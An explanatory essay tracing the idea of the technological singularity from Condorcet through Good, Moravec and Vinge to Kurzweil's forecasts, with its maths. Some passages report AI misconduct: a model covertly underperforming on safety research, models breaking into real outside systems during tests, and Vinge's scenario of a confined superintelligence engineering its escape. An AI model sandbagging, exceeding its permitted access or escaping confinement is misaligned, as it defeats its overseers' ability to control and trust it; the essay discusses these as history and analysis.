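# The technological singularity as a millennial narrative: the term, Kurzweil's forecasts and their critics

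## The word "singularity" before Vinge's 1993 essay

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people's present models of the world. In most versions, the intelligence is a computer that can outthink its designers and so design its own successor, and each successor can do the same. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the phrase famous with his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The word "singularity" is much older in mathematics and physics, and writers on technology borrowed from both.

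### Three curves and a black hole

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value. For example, as x shrinks to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, 1/x grows to 10, 100 and 1,000, and at zero it is undefined. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes a graphed equation that veers off towards infinity and stops yielding physically useful results.

Whether technological growth could contain such a point depends on the kind of growth. A quantity that grows exponentially rises by a constant percentage each year, so its doubling time never changes. If it starts at 1 and doubles every two years, its size after t years is 2^(t/2), which is 1,024 after twenty years. However large it becomes, it is still finite on every date.

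The formula 1/(20 − t), with t in years, is an example of hyperbolic growth. It starts at 0.05, and the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, and the third two and a half. Since each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many occur before year 20, when the formula divides by zero. An exponential quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size (dx/dt = kx), while this one grows at a rate equal to the square of its size (dx/dt = x²), so its percentage growth rate keeps rising.

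Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off. With a ceiling of 1,000 and the same start as the exponential above, the formula is 1,000/(1 + 999 × 2^(−t/2)).

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 181 | 153 | 0.2 |
| 19 | 724 | 420 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | no value |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | −0.1 |

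Only the hyperbola has a true singularity. Beyond year 20 its formula returns negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population or an economy. No real quantity becomes infinite, so anything that has been following a hyperbola has to leave it before the singularity. In the first two columns, the exponential and the logistic differ by about 3 per cent at year 10, so someone with ten years of slightly noisy data could not tell which curve they were on.

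Physicists use "singularity" for the centre of a black hole. *Introducing the black hole* (Ruffini and Wheeler, 1971) describes what happens to an observer who follows a collapsing star inward. Once the observer crosses a critical surface, the horizon, no force can hold them back, and a finite time later the matter around them reaches "indefinitely high density". Light from inside the horizon never gets out, so anyone who stays outside sees none of this. The theory breaks down at the centre, but nothing need be infinite at the horizon. People who write about a technological singularity often use the word to mean a limit on what anyone can foresee, which corresponds to the horizon rather than the centre.

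### Condorcet as a forerunner

The idea that progress speeds itself up is older than the vocabulary of the singularity. Nicolas de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary, set it out in a history of the human mind that he wrote while hiding from arrest during the Terror. The book was published after he died in prison in 1794. In *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, Prasad (2019) argues that Condorcet was the first to model an intelligence explosion mathematically, that he saw history as accelerating, and that he made predictions twentieth-century writers unknowingly repeated.

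The mathematical part of the claim is the weakest. It rests on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which says that if people vote independently on whether a statement is true, and each is more likely than not to be right, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Prasad calls this limit "Condorcet's singularity" and joins it to a feedback loop, in which wiser majorities bring better schooling and health, which in turn bring more and wiser voters. But a probability cannot grow to infinity. As it approaches 1, it resembles the top of the S-curve, where each addition counts for less than the last.

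Condorcet's own words support the other two parts better. In the book's last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he wrote that the progress of the sciences secures that of teaching, "which again accelerates in its turn that of the sciences". His example was that a young man leaving school might already know more of the principles of mathematics than Newton had. He expected human life to lengthen without any limit that could be named, and thought the human mind itself might improve by inheritance. He also supposed that people of a remote age would have knowledge of which his contemporaries "can scarcely form an idea", which hints at the later idea that the far future is unintelligible.

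Yet Condorcet gave "indefinite" progress two senses. A quantity could approach a limit forever without reaching it, or "in the immensity of ages" it could pass any bound. He said he did not know which sense applied to human improvement, and neither specifies a date. The machines he described were looms and instruments, and he thought science could advance without end even if the power of the human intellect stayed the same. He deserves credit for the idea of feedback between knowledge and the means of getting it, but hardly any for the idea of a machine that designs a better machine.

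### Von Neumann, Good and Moravec

The first known use of "singularity" for a turning point in human history is in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, written for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

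That single sentence is weaker evidence than most retellings suggest. Ulam gave no date for the conversation. He put von Neumann's preceding remark, about humanity perhaps losing its interest in science, in quotation marks, but he didn't do the same for the singularity sentence, so the word may be Ulam's own. Ulam (1957) also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter that December, that he had written the first draft "in haste" to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes.

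In mathematics, "essential" has a technical sense. Near an essential singularity, a function neither settles on a value nor heads for infinity. The function e^(1/x) has an essential singularity at zero. It grows without bound as x approaches zero from the positive side and shrinks to zero from the negative side, and for complex numbers it takes almost every possible value in any neighbourhood of the point, however small. Ulam and von Neumann may have meant the word in this sense, or only as emphasis. A page later, Ulam described von Neumann's way of forecasting from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", which means extending a function beyond the region where it is first known. No such extension can reach a singularity. By Ulam's account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the coming and the course of the Second World War were right, but his fear of another calamity almost immediately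 afterwards proved wrong.

Thinking machines, which the sentence does not mention, came from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

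Good's paper grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, and it cites three of his earlier pieces on the intelligence explosion, the first a 1951 book review. He found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction. B. V. Bowden, for example, had missed it when he said on British television that there was no sense in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He thought its value to the world would be immense, "although the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, most likely with a very large artificial neural network. No one built one by then, but his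 guess about neural networks now looks very good.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher then at Stanford, arrived at a similar loop by starting from hardware. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) used human vision to estimate how much faster computers would have to become to match a nervous system. He estimated that the visual system performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, such as detecting edges, each on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard research computer of the day, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation. By this estimate it was 1.6 million times too slow, a figure he cut to 100,000 because a general-purpose computer could skip some of the work.

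Moravec concluded from the falling price of electronics that engineers could close a millionfold gap in ten years, and that machines able to think as well as people might then begin to appear, provided software kept pace. People would employ these machines as programmers and engineers to improve their own design, making each generation smarter and cheaper than the last. He also imagined minds moved from brains into computers and a "super-consciousness" spreading from the solar system. He had moved the date by the time of *Mind Children* (1988), in which he imagined a "postbiological world dominated by self-improving, thinking machines". In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled calculating in the mid-1980s that a $10,000 machine would have enough computing power for a human brain by about 2020 or 2030.

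Moravec's method matters more for this history than any one of the dates. Good had offered a probability without a calculation, whereas Moravec estimated the brain's computing power, plotted how much computing power a dollar buys over time, and read off the year in which the lines cross. Vinge and Ray Kurzweil both later argued from hardware trends in the same way. The argument is weakest in its proviso about software, because a price curve for transistors can't show whether anyone will know what to run on them.

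### The *Omni* column of January 1983

Vinge connected the word "singularity" with machine intelligence in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes as its earliest example. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity", which he compared to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Nobody could see into it, and people would no longer be able to understand the world that followed. Strictly, the horizon of a black hole blocks an onlooker's view, but the comparison caught on.

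Part of Vinge's evidence was a problem in his own field, science fiction. He thought the singularity already troubled a number of writers because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. A writer who set a story more than a century ahead, he argued, needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. This is a claim about what authors can imagine, which is much weaker than a claim about what will happen, but it does explain his choice of word. In a later interview with *Wired*, quoted by Elon University, Vinge said he called the event a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

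Vinge's singularity involved no formula that goes to infinity, but Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, came closer to one in 1985. According to Prasad's summary, he described six milestones leading to machines that approach infinite intelligence in a finite time. This growth is again hyperbolic, with a singularity in the strict sense.

In a 2001 interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing" as his own, since it concerned technical progress so advanced that nobody could know what came next. For Vinge, the essential point was that technology creates something smarter than a human being. Other writers blurred the distinction early on. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, a character explains the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. The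 character credits Vinge, but the meaning is much closer to von Neumann's.

In the same interview, Vinge recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. His recollection, nineteen years later, is the only support for that date. The evidence for his first use in print is firm. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the *Omni* column as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", and Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, reproduced the page from the January 1983 issue. Many accounts nevertheless give 1993. The website Afflictor credits that year's essay with having "coined the word", and History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* dates the column itself to January 1993, ten years too late. Vinge gave the idea its full statement in 1993, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored,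 and the essay spread widely online.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, then predicted in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the event would happen in 2045, and hoped that people would merge with their machines and escape death. Critics recognised the outline of a religious story, in which the present world soon ends and the faithful pass into a better one. They took up the mocking phrase "the Rapture for nerds", which SF Encyclopedia traces to a character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. The phrase refers to the Christian belief that Christ will carry believers up to heaven in the last days.

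## What Vinge argued in 1993

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at VISION-21, a symposium held in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. Volunteers at NASA's Lewis Research Center had set up the VISION-21 group so that engineers could discuss ideas too remote for their daily work, and they also invited Moravec to speak. NASA published the essay in the proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993), alongside a proposal to organise the colonisation of the Milky Way, so its publication does not show that the agency endorsed Vinge's argument.

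In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth and called it a singularity because it was a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

### Four routes and one trend

Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network and its users might "wake up" as a single superhuman intelligence. People might become so closely linked to computers that they would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

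He thought that having several routes was a reason for confidence. If the four were independent and each had a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. But Vinge wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013), a reprint with notes from 2003, adds that the fourth does too, indirectly. The routes were therefore not independent, and all four could fail together if the hardware trend failed.

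Vinge also used that trend as evidence for a date. He cited Moravec's *Mind Children* for the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware improvement. But Moravec's method also depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and experts disagreed widely about that. Vinge described a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation ran in August 1992. Most participants thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold gap takes 15 years to close and a ten-billionfold gap takes 50, until about 2042.

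Vinge agreed with the majority and predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The first forecast failed, because no machine had surpassed people in all areas when the thirty years ended in March 2023. The second remains open until the end of 2030. Vinge stood by it in his notes of 2003, and Vinge (2010) repeated it in a talk to AI researchers.

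Vinge relied on Good's argument for the runaway and added an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each possibility in the real world. People can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman mind would do this faster still. Vinge thought that developments people expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century.

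### The signs he expected

Vinge listed signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small elite did truly productive work and "true technological unemployment" arrived. The automation is well under way. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 per cent for its best model. These figures count projects, however, and don't show how many freelancers have lost work.

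He also expected ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, in the 1960s, a new idea seemed to take decades to sink into the culture, and by 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. This would be hard to test, but he also predicted that the singularity would loom larger until the notion became commonplace, which is easier to check. He was right about the notion. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, as Reason (November 2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

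Vinge's last symptom was surprise. He thought that whatever set off the runaway might astonish even the researchers, and he imagined them protesting that they "were just tweaking some parameters". In the symposium's panel discussion, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked how anyone could design something more intelligent than themselves. Vinge replied that "design" would have to mean less. People would let their tools produce partial solutions, keep the ones that worked, and end up, as parents do, with a creature they did not understand.

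That is close to how engineers make AI now. They set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network, then find out afterwards what it can do. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company had not found the exact cause. Vinge looks less right that the event as a whole would surprise the people who bring it about, because the companies now discuss superhuman machines in public months or years before they expect to have them.

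### The signs that it was not coming

Vinge also asked what people would see if he was wrong. He took seriously the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that minds do something no algorithm can, and the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer can run a program without understanding anything. If either was right, or if neurons were as powerful as the second minority at the workshop suspected, there might never be a singularity. In that case, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex chip design. Machines would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably see this period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

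One hardware curve did level off roughly on time, when the clock speed of single processors stopped climbing in about 2005. Chip makers responded by running many processors in parallel, and total computing power kept growing. In 2010 Vinge noted that the largest machines had passed a thousand trillion operations a second and still seemed to be on Moravec's track. The opening remarks in the NASA proceedings had described this pattern, in which each technology follows an S-curve until engineers move to a new one.

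Vinge's first route combined being "awake" with being superhumanly intelligent, but in 2026 the two look separable. Machines do a great deal of skilled intellectual work, yet even their makers don't know whether they experience anything, and there is no agreed test for whether a machine is awake. The intellectual runaway is easier to look for, but the evidence for it is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). At the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

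By 2003 Vinge had decided that his essay missed the best argument against him, which was that engineers might build hardware as powerful as a brain and still not know how to organise it. In his notes, he offered a half-joking law that the most software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, or S = c log H. If hardware doubles every two years, H = 2^(t/2), so log H is proportional to t, and software improves by a fixed amount each year, with no runaway growth. A computer a million times more powerful than today's would bring only twice the gain in software that a computer a thousand times more powerful would.

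Vinge named two trends to watch for an answer: progress with large software projects and the use of biological methods on massively parallel machines. The second fairly describes the neural networks behind current AI, which engineers train on thousands of processors at once. Training does most of the work of organising a network's parts, so engineers don't have to do it by hand.

### Why nobody could prevent or confine it

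Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that work would continue even if every government were terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Laws or customs forbidding the work would only ensure that someone else did it first.

This is a good argument against a ban in one country. It is weaker against a ban that every country could verify, since each would know that its rivals had also given up the advantage. Vinge did not discuss that case, and no one has tested it. The American bill of 2026 has not become law, and no treaty bans the work.

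Vinge doubted that people could keep a superhuman intelligence confined if they failed to prevent one. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed physically confining such machines or binding them by rules, and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house with only a narrow channel to the outside, and with jailers who think a million times more slowly. For every minute that passed for the jailers, the prisoner would have nearly two years to think of "helpful advice" that would also provide a way out.

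Experience so far suggests that an AI can escape with less cunning than that. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company found no attempt at concealment. These cases support Vinge's conclusion that confinement is impractical, but for a more ordinary reason than his, which is that the people responsible for confinement make mistakes.

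The alternative was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. Vinge called this a wonderful dream, but thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favour the dangerous machine. The AI companies train their models to follow rules, and those models lead the market, so some rules are compatible with commercial success. But the incidents above show that these rules are not yet strict enough to be safe, and Vinge may still be right that rules that strict would make a machine less competitive.

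### Fast minds and different minds

Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human's that only runs faster. He guessed that such an entity would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, that would be tens of thousands of years of thought. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would produce a single human insight. The result might be different, he added, if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind would give better guesses about the world after the singularity.

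The panel at the symposium disagreed about whether a faster mind is a smarter one. Moravec held that a machine that is like people but faster is smarter, because people with enough paper and sharp pencils can handle problems of almost any size but run out of time. Landis answered that people admire Einstein for discovering relativity, and would still have been impressed if it had taken him fifty years. The disagreement depends on whether some problems are closed to people at any speed, as algebra is to a dog. If they are, strong superhumanity is a real category and its products may be incomprehensible to people. If Moravec was right, people could in principle follow anything a superhuman mind did, given enough time, and much of the mystery in Vinge's singularity would be a matter of speed. The comparison with a dog does not settle the question, because dogs have neither language nor writing,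 and those may be what removes the limit.

Vinge thought the new era could be "pretty bad". The human race might become extinct, and other outcomes might be even more frightening. Larger minds might still want components of roughly human intelligence, and use some of them only to process signals. Other components might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. These could be the closest thing to human beings left. Vinge remembered a rule of Good's that might help, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors", but could not find where Good had written it. He said most of his friends did not believe in it, since it is hard to explain what anyone gains by following it.

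Vinge thought people might still be able to choose the starting conditions, since they would set the event off, much as a small disturbance sets off an avalanche. In his 2003 notes he added that this depends on the speed of the change. In a "hard takeoff", the change to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, and he thought it would be very hard to plan for, especially if two countries were racing each other. A "soft takeoff" takes decades or more than a century and leaves time for experiment. In a 2008 essay quoted by Gizmodo, he argued that a hard takeoff should be taken seriously because malicious software can spread very fast and early humans changed the world orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. Neither comparison is close, because a computer worm copies itself without getting smarter and the rise of humans took far longer than a few hundred hours.

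### Intelligence amplification

Vinge hoped the singularity could start more gently through what he called intelligence amplification (IA), using computers to make people more intelligent instead of building an intelligence from scratch. He thought this was already happening without anyone noticing. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. He also expected IA to be much easier because it starts with human beings, in whom evolution has already solved the hardest problems.

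Among other projects, Vinge proposed letting teams of a human and a computer enter chess tournaments, and developing interfaces that would free people from sitting in front of a machine, which smartphones have since provided. He thought the internet might reach the singularity before any of his other proposals. He also considered wiring computers to the brain. He thought a link of 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, and that one through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but only if surgeons could precisely place a huge web of electrodes. Since an adult brain might be unable to use such a connection as an extra sense, he suggested trying it on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around it.

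In 2026 pure AI is ahead of partnership between humans and machines, the route Vinge thought was easier. Such a partnership is stable only while the human has something to add. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, began as one. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the company's AI until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

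Vinge had hoped that IA would also be safer, since people would take part in the change themselves, but he gave up this hope by the end of his list. A reader of his draft had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also argued that millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from nothing might be kinder than one "based on fang and talon". He was a little more hopeful in 2010. He still thought that sudden, extreme amplification would be unsafe, because people are "naturally bloody-minded", but added that it could happen gradually. His objection is a useful reminder that a human with more power is not automatically safer than a machine. However, the danger from a machine is unknown, and a mind with no history of violence could still be harmful.

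### The best case, and good and evil

At the end of the essay, Vinge supposed that people could have everything they wanted from the singularity. They would become their own successors, anyone who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and lives could last as long as the universe.

Vinge thought that even his best case would go wrong, or at least become strange. A mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. A mind that kept growing would eventually look back at the person it had been and might feel nothing in common with them. In either case, it is doubtful that anyone would have the immortality they asked for. Vinge also expected that minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and that parts of a self could be copied and merged, so it might not be clear how many people there were. He saw this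 future as a place "where we can truly know one another", but also as a lot like his worst case.

Vinge concluded that the world after the singularity would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly. This is plausible for the best case, since promises, property and punishment all depend on telling one person from another over time. It is not true of the worst case, because the killing of every human being still fits the old frame. Vinge's claim that nobody can understand the new world is also in some tension with the detail in which he describes it. Most of that detail comes from what computers already do, such as copying files and sending data quickly.

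Vinge did not think that ethics would disappear. He saw hints of a new version in Good's rule and in the idea that the speed of communication between two minds might decide whether they count as one. He ended with the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown human comprehension. When journalists later asked him whether the singularity was a new version of the religious apocalypse, Vinge replied that there are "religious analogies in all directions", and that a world full of tiny networked computers, one of his newer proposed routes to the singularity, was closer to animism.

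### The 2007 talk

Vinge returned to the possibility of being wrong in February 2007, in a talk for the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking. In his notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he said he still regarded the singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome". The foundation's summary of the talk shortens this to the most likely outcome, which is a stronger claim because it implies that the singularity is also more likely than a catastrophe such as nuclear war.

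Vinge imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which software never catches up with hardware. Larger and larger projects collapse, until no amount of money can hide the failure. Customers stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use, so manufacturers stop improving them, even though physics would allow it. Vinge pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes, asking where the singularity is. In 1993 he had already described stalled hardware progress as a sign that the singularity would not happen, and this scenario adds an economic reason for the stall. So far, demand for AI has instead driven enormous spending on chips.

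Three futures could follow. In the first, countries go back to threatening each other with nuclear weapons, and one "bad afternoon" destroys civilisation. In the second, the population settles at about three billion and people live long, educated and peaceful lives. In the third, disasters and recoveries follow each other for thousands of years, and the heroes are archaeologists who dig up old software. Vinge thought the third much more plausible than the second. His remedy was to settle people beyond Earth, which first required cutting the cost of reaching orbit at least tenfold. He had long wanted cheap launches, and chose them in 1993 when Landis asked the panel which technology they would wish for.

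Vinge was calmer about machines than he had been in 1993. According to the summary, he doubted that AIs would exterminate humanity, because they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup that can work without a network. When the foundation's host asked how long AIs would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, Vinge said "about four hours."

Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) reported that he died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, aged 79. His forecast window had almost seven years left.

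## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge adopted Moravec's claim that hardware would keep improving steadily but said little about why it should. Kurzweil offered a reason, which he called the law of accelerating returns. It holds that living things and technologies both evolve faster and faster because each advance becomes a tool for making the next. He used this law and an estimate of the brain's computing power to forecast a machine with human-level intelligence in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

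Kurzweil has restated the law several times. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he wrote that as order increases, important events follow each other at shorter intervals. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he claimed that the speed and cost-effectiveness of technology rise exponentially, and that the rate of growth does too. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives the fullest statement and applies the law to any evolutionary process. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) concentrates on information technologies, which become exponentially cheaper because each generation makes the next easier to design. It keeps his forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

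### How the argument runs

Kurzweil's law begins with feedback, in which the results of one stage help produce the next. In biology, DNA recorded designs that worked, so later experiments could build on them. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2005 they were designing new computers on existing ones, which worked out many of the details.

Kurzweil's other premise is that as one technology nears its limits, researchers have more and more reason to develop a replacement. He calls each method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, a paradigm, and argues that each paradigm follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. In the 1950s engineers made vacuum tubes smaller until they could go no further. Transistors, already sold in portable radios, replaced tubes in computers after about 1960. Kurzweil plotted forty-nine machines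 from the twentieth century and found that growth continued through five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to be the sixth.

Kurzweil concluded that the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing exponentially, even though each computing technology eventually stops improving. In his data the growth also sped up, with the doubling time falling from three years at the beginning of the twentieth century to two in the middle and about one by 2005.

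The premise about paradigms is weaker than the one about feedback, because it rests on four changes of technology in a single industry. Demand for a successor explains why engineers look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one in time. Kurzweil's best support comes from physics. He calculated that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 10^42 calculations a second, 10^26 times his estimate for a human brain, which leaves plenty of room for new paradigms.

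The law also covers much more than the computing data can support. Kurzweil said that evolution increases order, by which he meant how well information fits a purpose. He could measure computers in calculations per second per dollar, but nobody has a unit for comparing the order in a trilobite with that in a printing press, so the claim that both belong to one exponential trend is an analogy.

Kurzweil built that analogy into a history of the universe in six epochs, which differ in where information is stored. It is stored in the structure of atoms in the epoch of physics and chemistry, in DNA in the epoch of biology, in patterns of neurons in the epoch of brains, and in hardware and software designs in the epoch of technology. The singularity begins in the fifth epoch, when human intelligence merges with its machines. In the sixth, Kurzweil wrote, "the universe wakes up", as intelligence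 spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computing. Someone could accept the first four epochs, which classify the past, and still doubt the last two.

### The model behind the law

The 2001 essay contains a small mathematical model, which Kurzweil set out again in "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", the appendix to the 2005 book. Its two main quantities are V, the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW. He also assumed that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to their computing power, so dW/dt = bV. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows exponentially.

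To explain why computing had sped up, Kurzweil added a variable, N, for the resources people spend on it, and assumed that N also grows exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = bNV. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now proportional to N, so it rises exponentially, and knowledge follows a double exponential. This grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date.

Kurzweil's conclusion depends on his assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to what is already known. A more general equation is dW/dt = W^p, where W is knowledge and p measures how much existing knowledge helps. If W starts at 1 and p is 1, W grows exponentially and passes 22,000 after ten units of time. If p is ½, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find, W reaches only 36 in the same time. If p is 2, W becomes infinite after one unit. Kurzweil's appendix discusses powers above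 1, but he rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy. The appendix does not discuss powers below 1, which a sceptic would propose.

Kurzweil called it conservative to assume that computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W), because innovations multiply each other's effects. Yet if each unit of knowledge multiplied computing power by a fixed factor, V would grow exponentially with W, and the model would reach infinity at a finite date. Modest changes to this one assumption therefore produce slow growth, exponential growth or a true singularity. Kurzweil chose the version that matched his data, so the model describes the trend he had already found and gives no independent reason to expect that trend to last.

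The double exponential has its own weakness because it depends entirely on the assumption about resources. Kurzweil reported that information technology grew from 4.2 per cent of gross domestic product in 1977 to 8.2 per cent in 1998. If that share kept doubling every 22 years, it would reach 100 per cent in the 2070s. After that, spending on computing could grow no faster than the economy. Kurzweil might have accepted the figure, since he expected information technology eventually to include the full range of economic activity, but this limit would still remove one source of the extra acceleration.

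### Twenty thousand years of progress

The best-known consequence of the law is that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. This follows from Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is 1, then in 2010 it is 2, so each calendar year brings two years of progress, and by 2100 it is 2^10, or 1,024.

The total depends on which rate is used for each decade. Using the rate at the start of each decade gives 10 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512), or 10,230 years. Using the rate at the end doubles that. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the area under the curve, 10/ln 2 × 1,023, or about 14,800 years.

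| Way of counting | Twentieth century | Twenty-first century |
|---|---|---|
| Each decade at its opening rate | 10 years | 10,230 years |
| Rate rising smoothly | 14 years | 14,759 years |
| Each decade at its closing rate | 20 years | 20,460 years |

Kurzweil estimated that the twentieth century contained twenty years of progress at the 2000 rate and that the twenty-first would contain twenty thousand. These figures match a calculation using closing rates, as does his statement that a century of progress at the 2000 rate would take only twenty-five years. With continuous growth, it would take thirty. His totals are therefore somewhat high even on his own premise, though the ratio between the two centuries is about a thousand by either method.

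Years of progress at today's rate are easy to confuse with calendar years. *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk, equates the changes of the next ninety years with those of the last 10,000. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, and each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, the next ninety years do contain about 10,000 years of progress at today's rate. But progress over the last 10,000 years was mostly much slower than it is today. If the rate had always doubled every decade, all of past history would amount to only about fourteen years of progress at the present rate, and the next ten years would match it.

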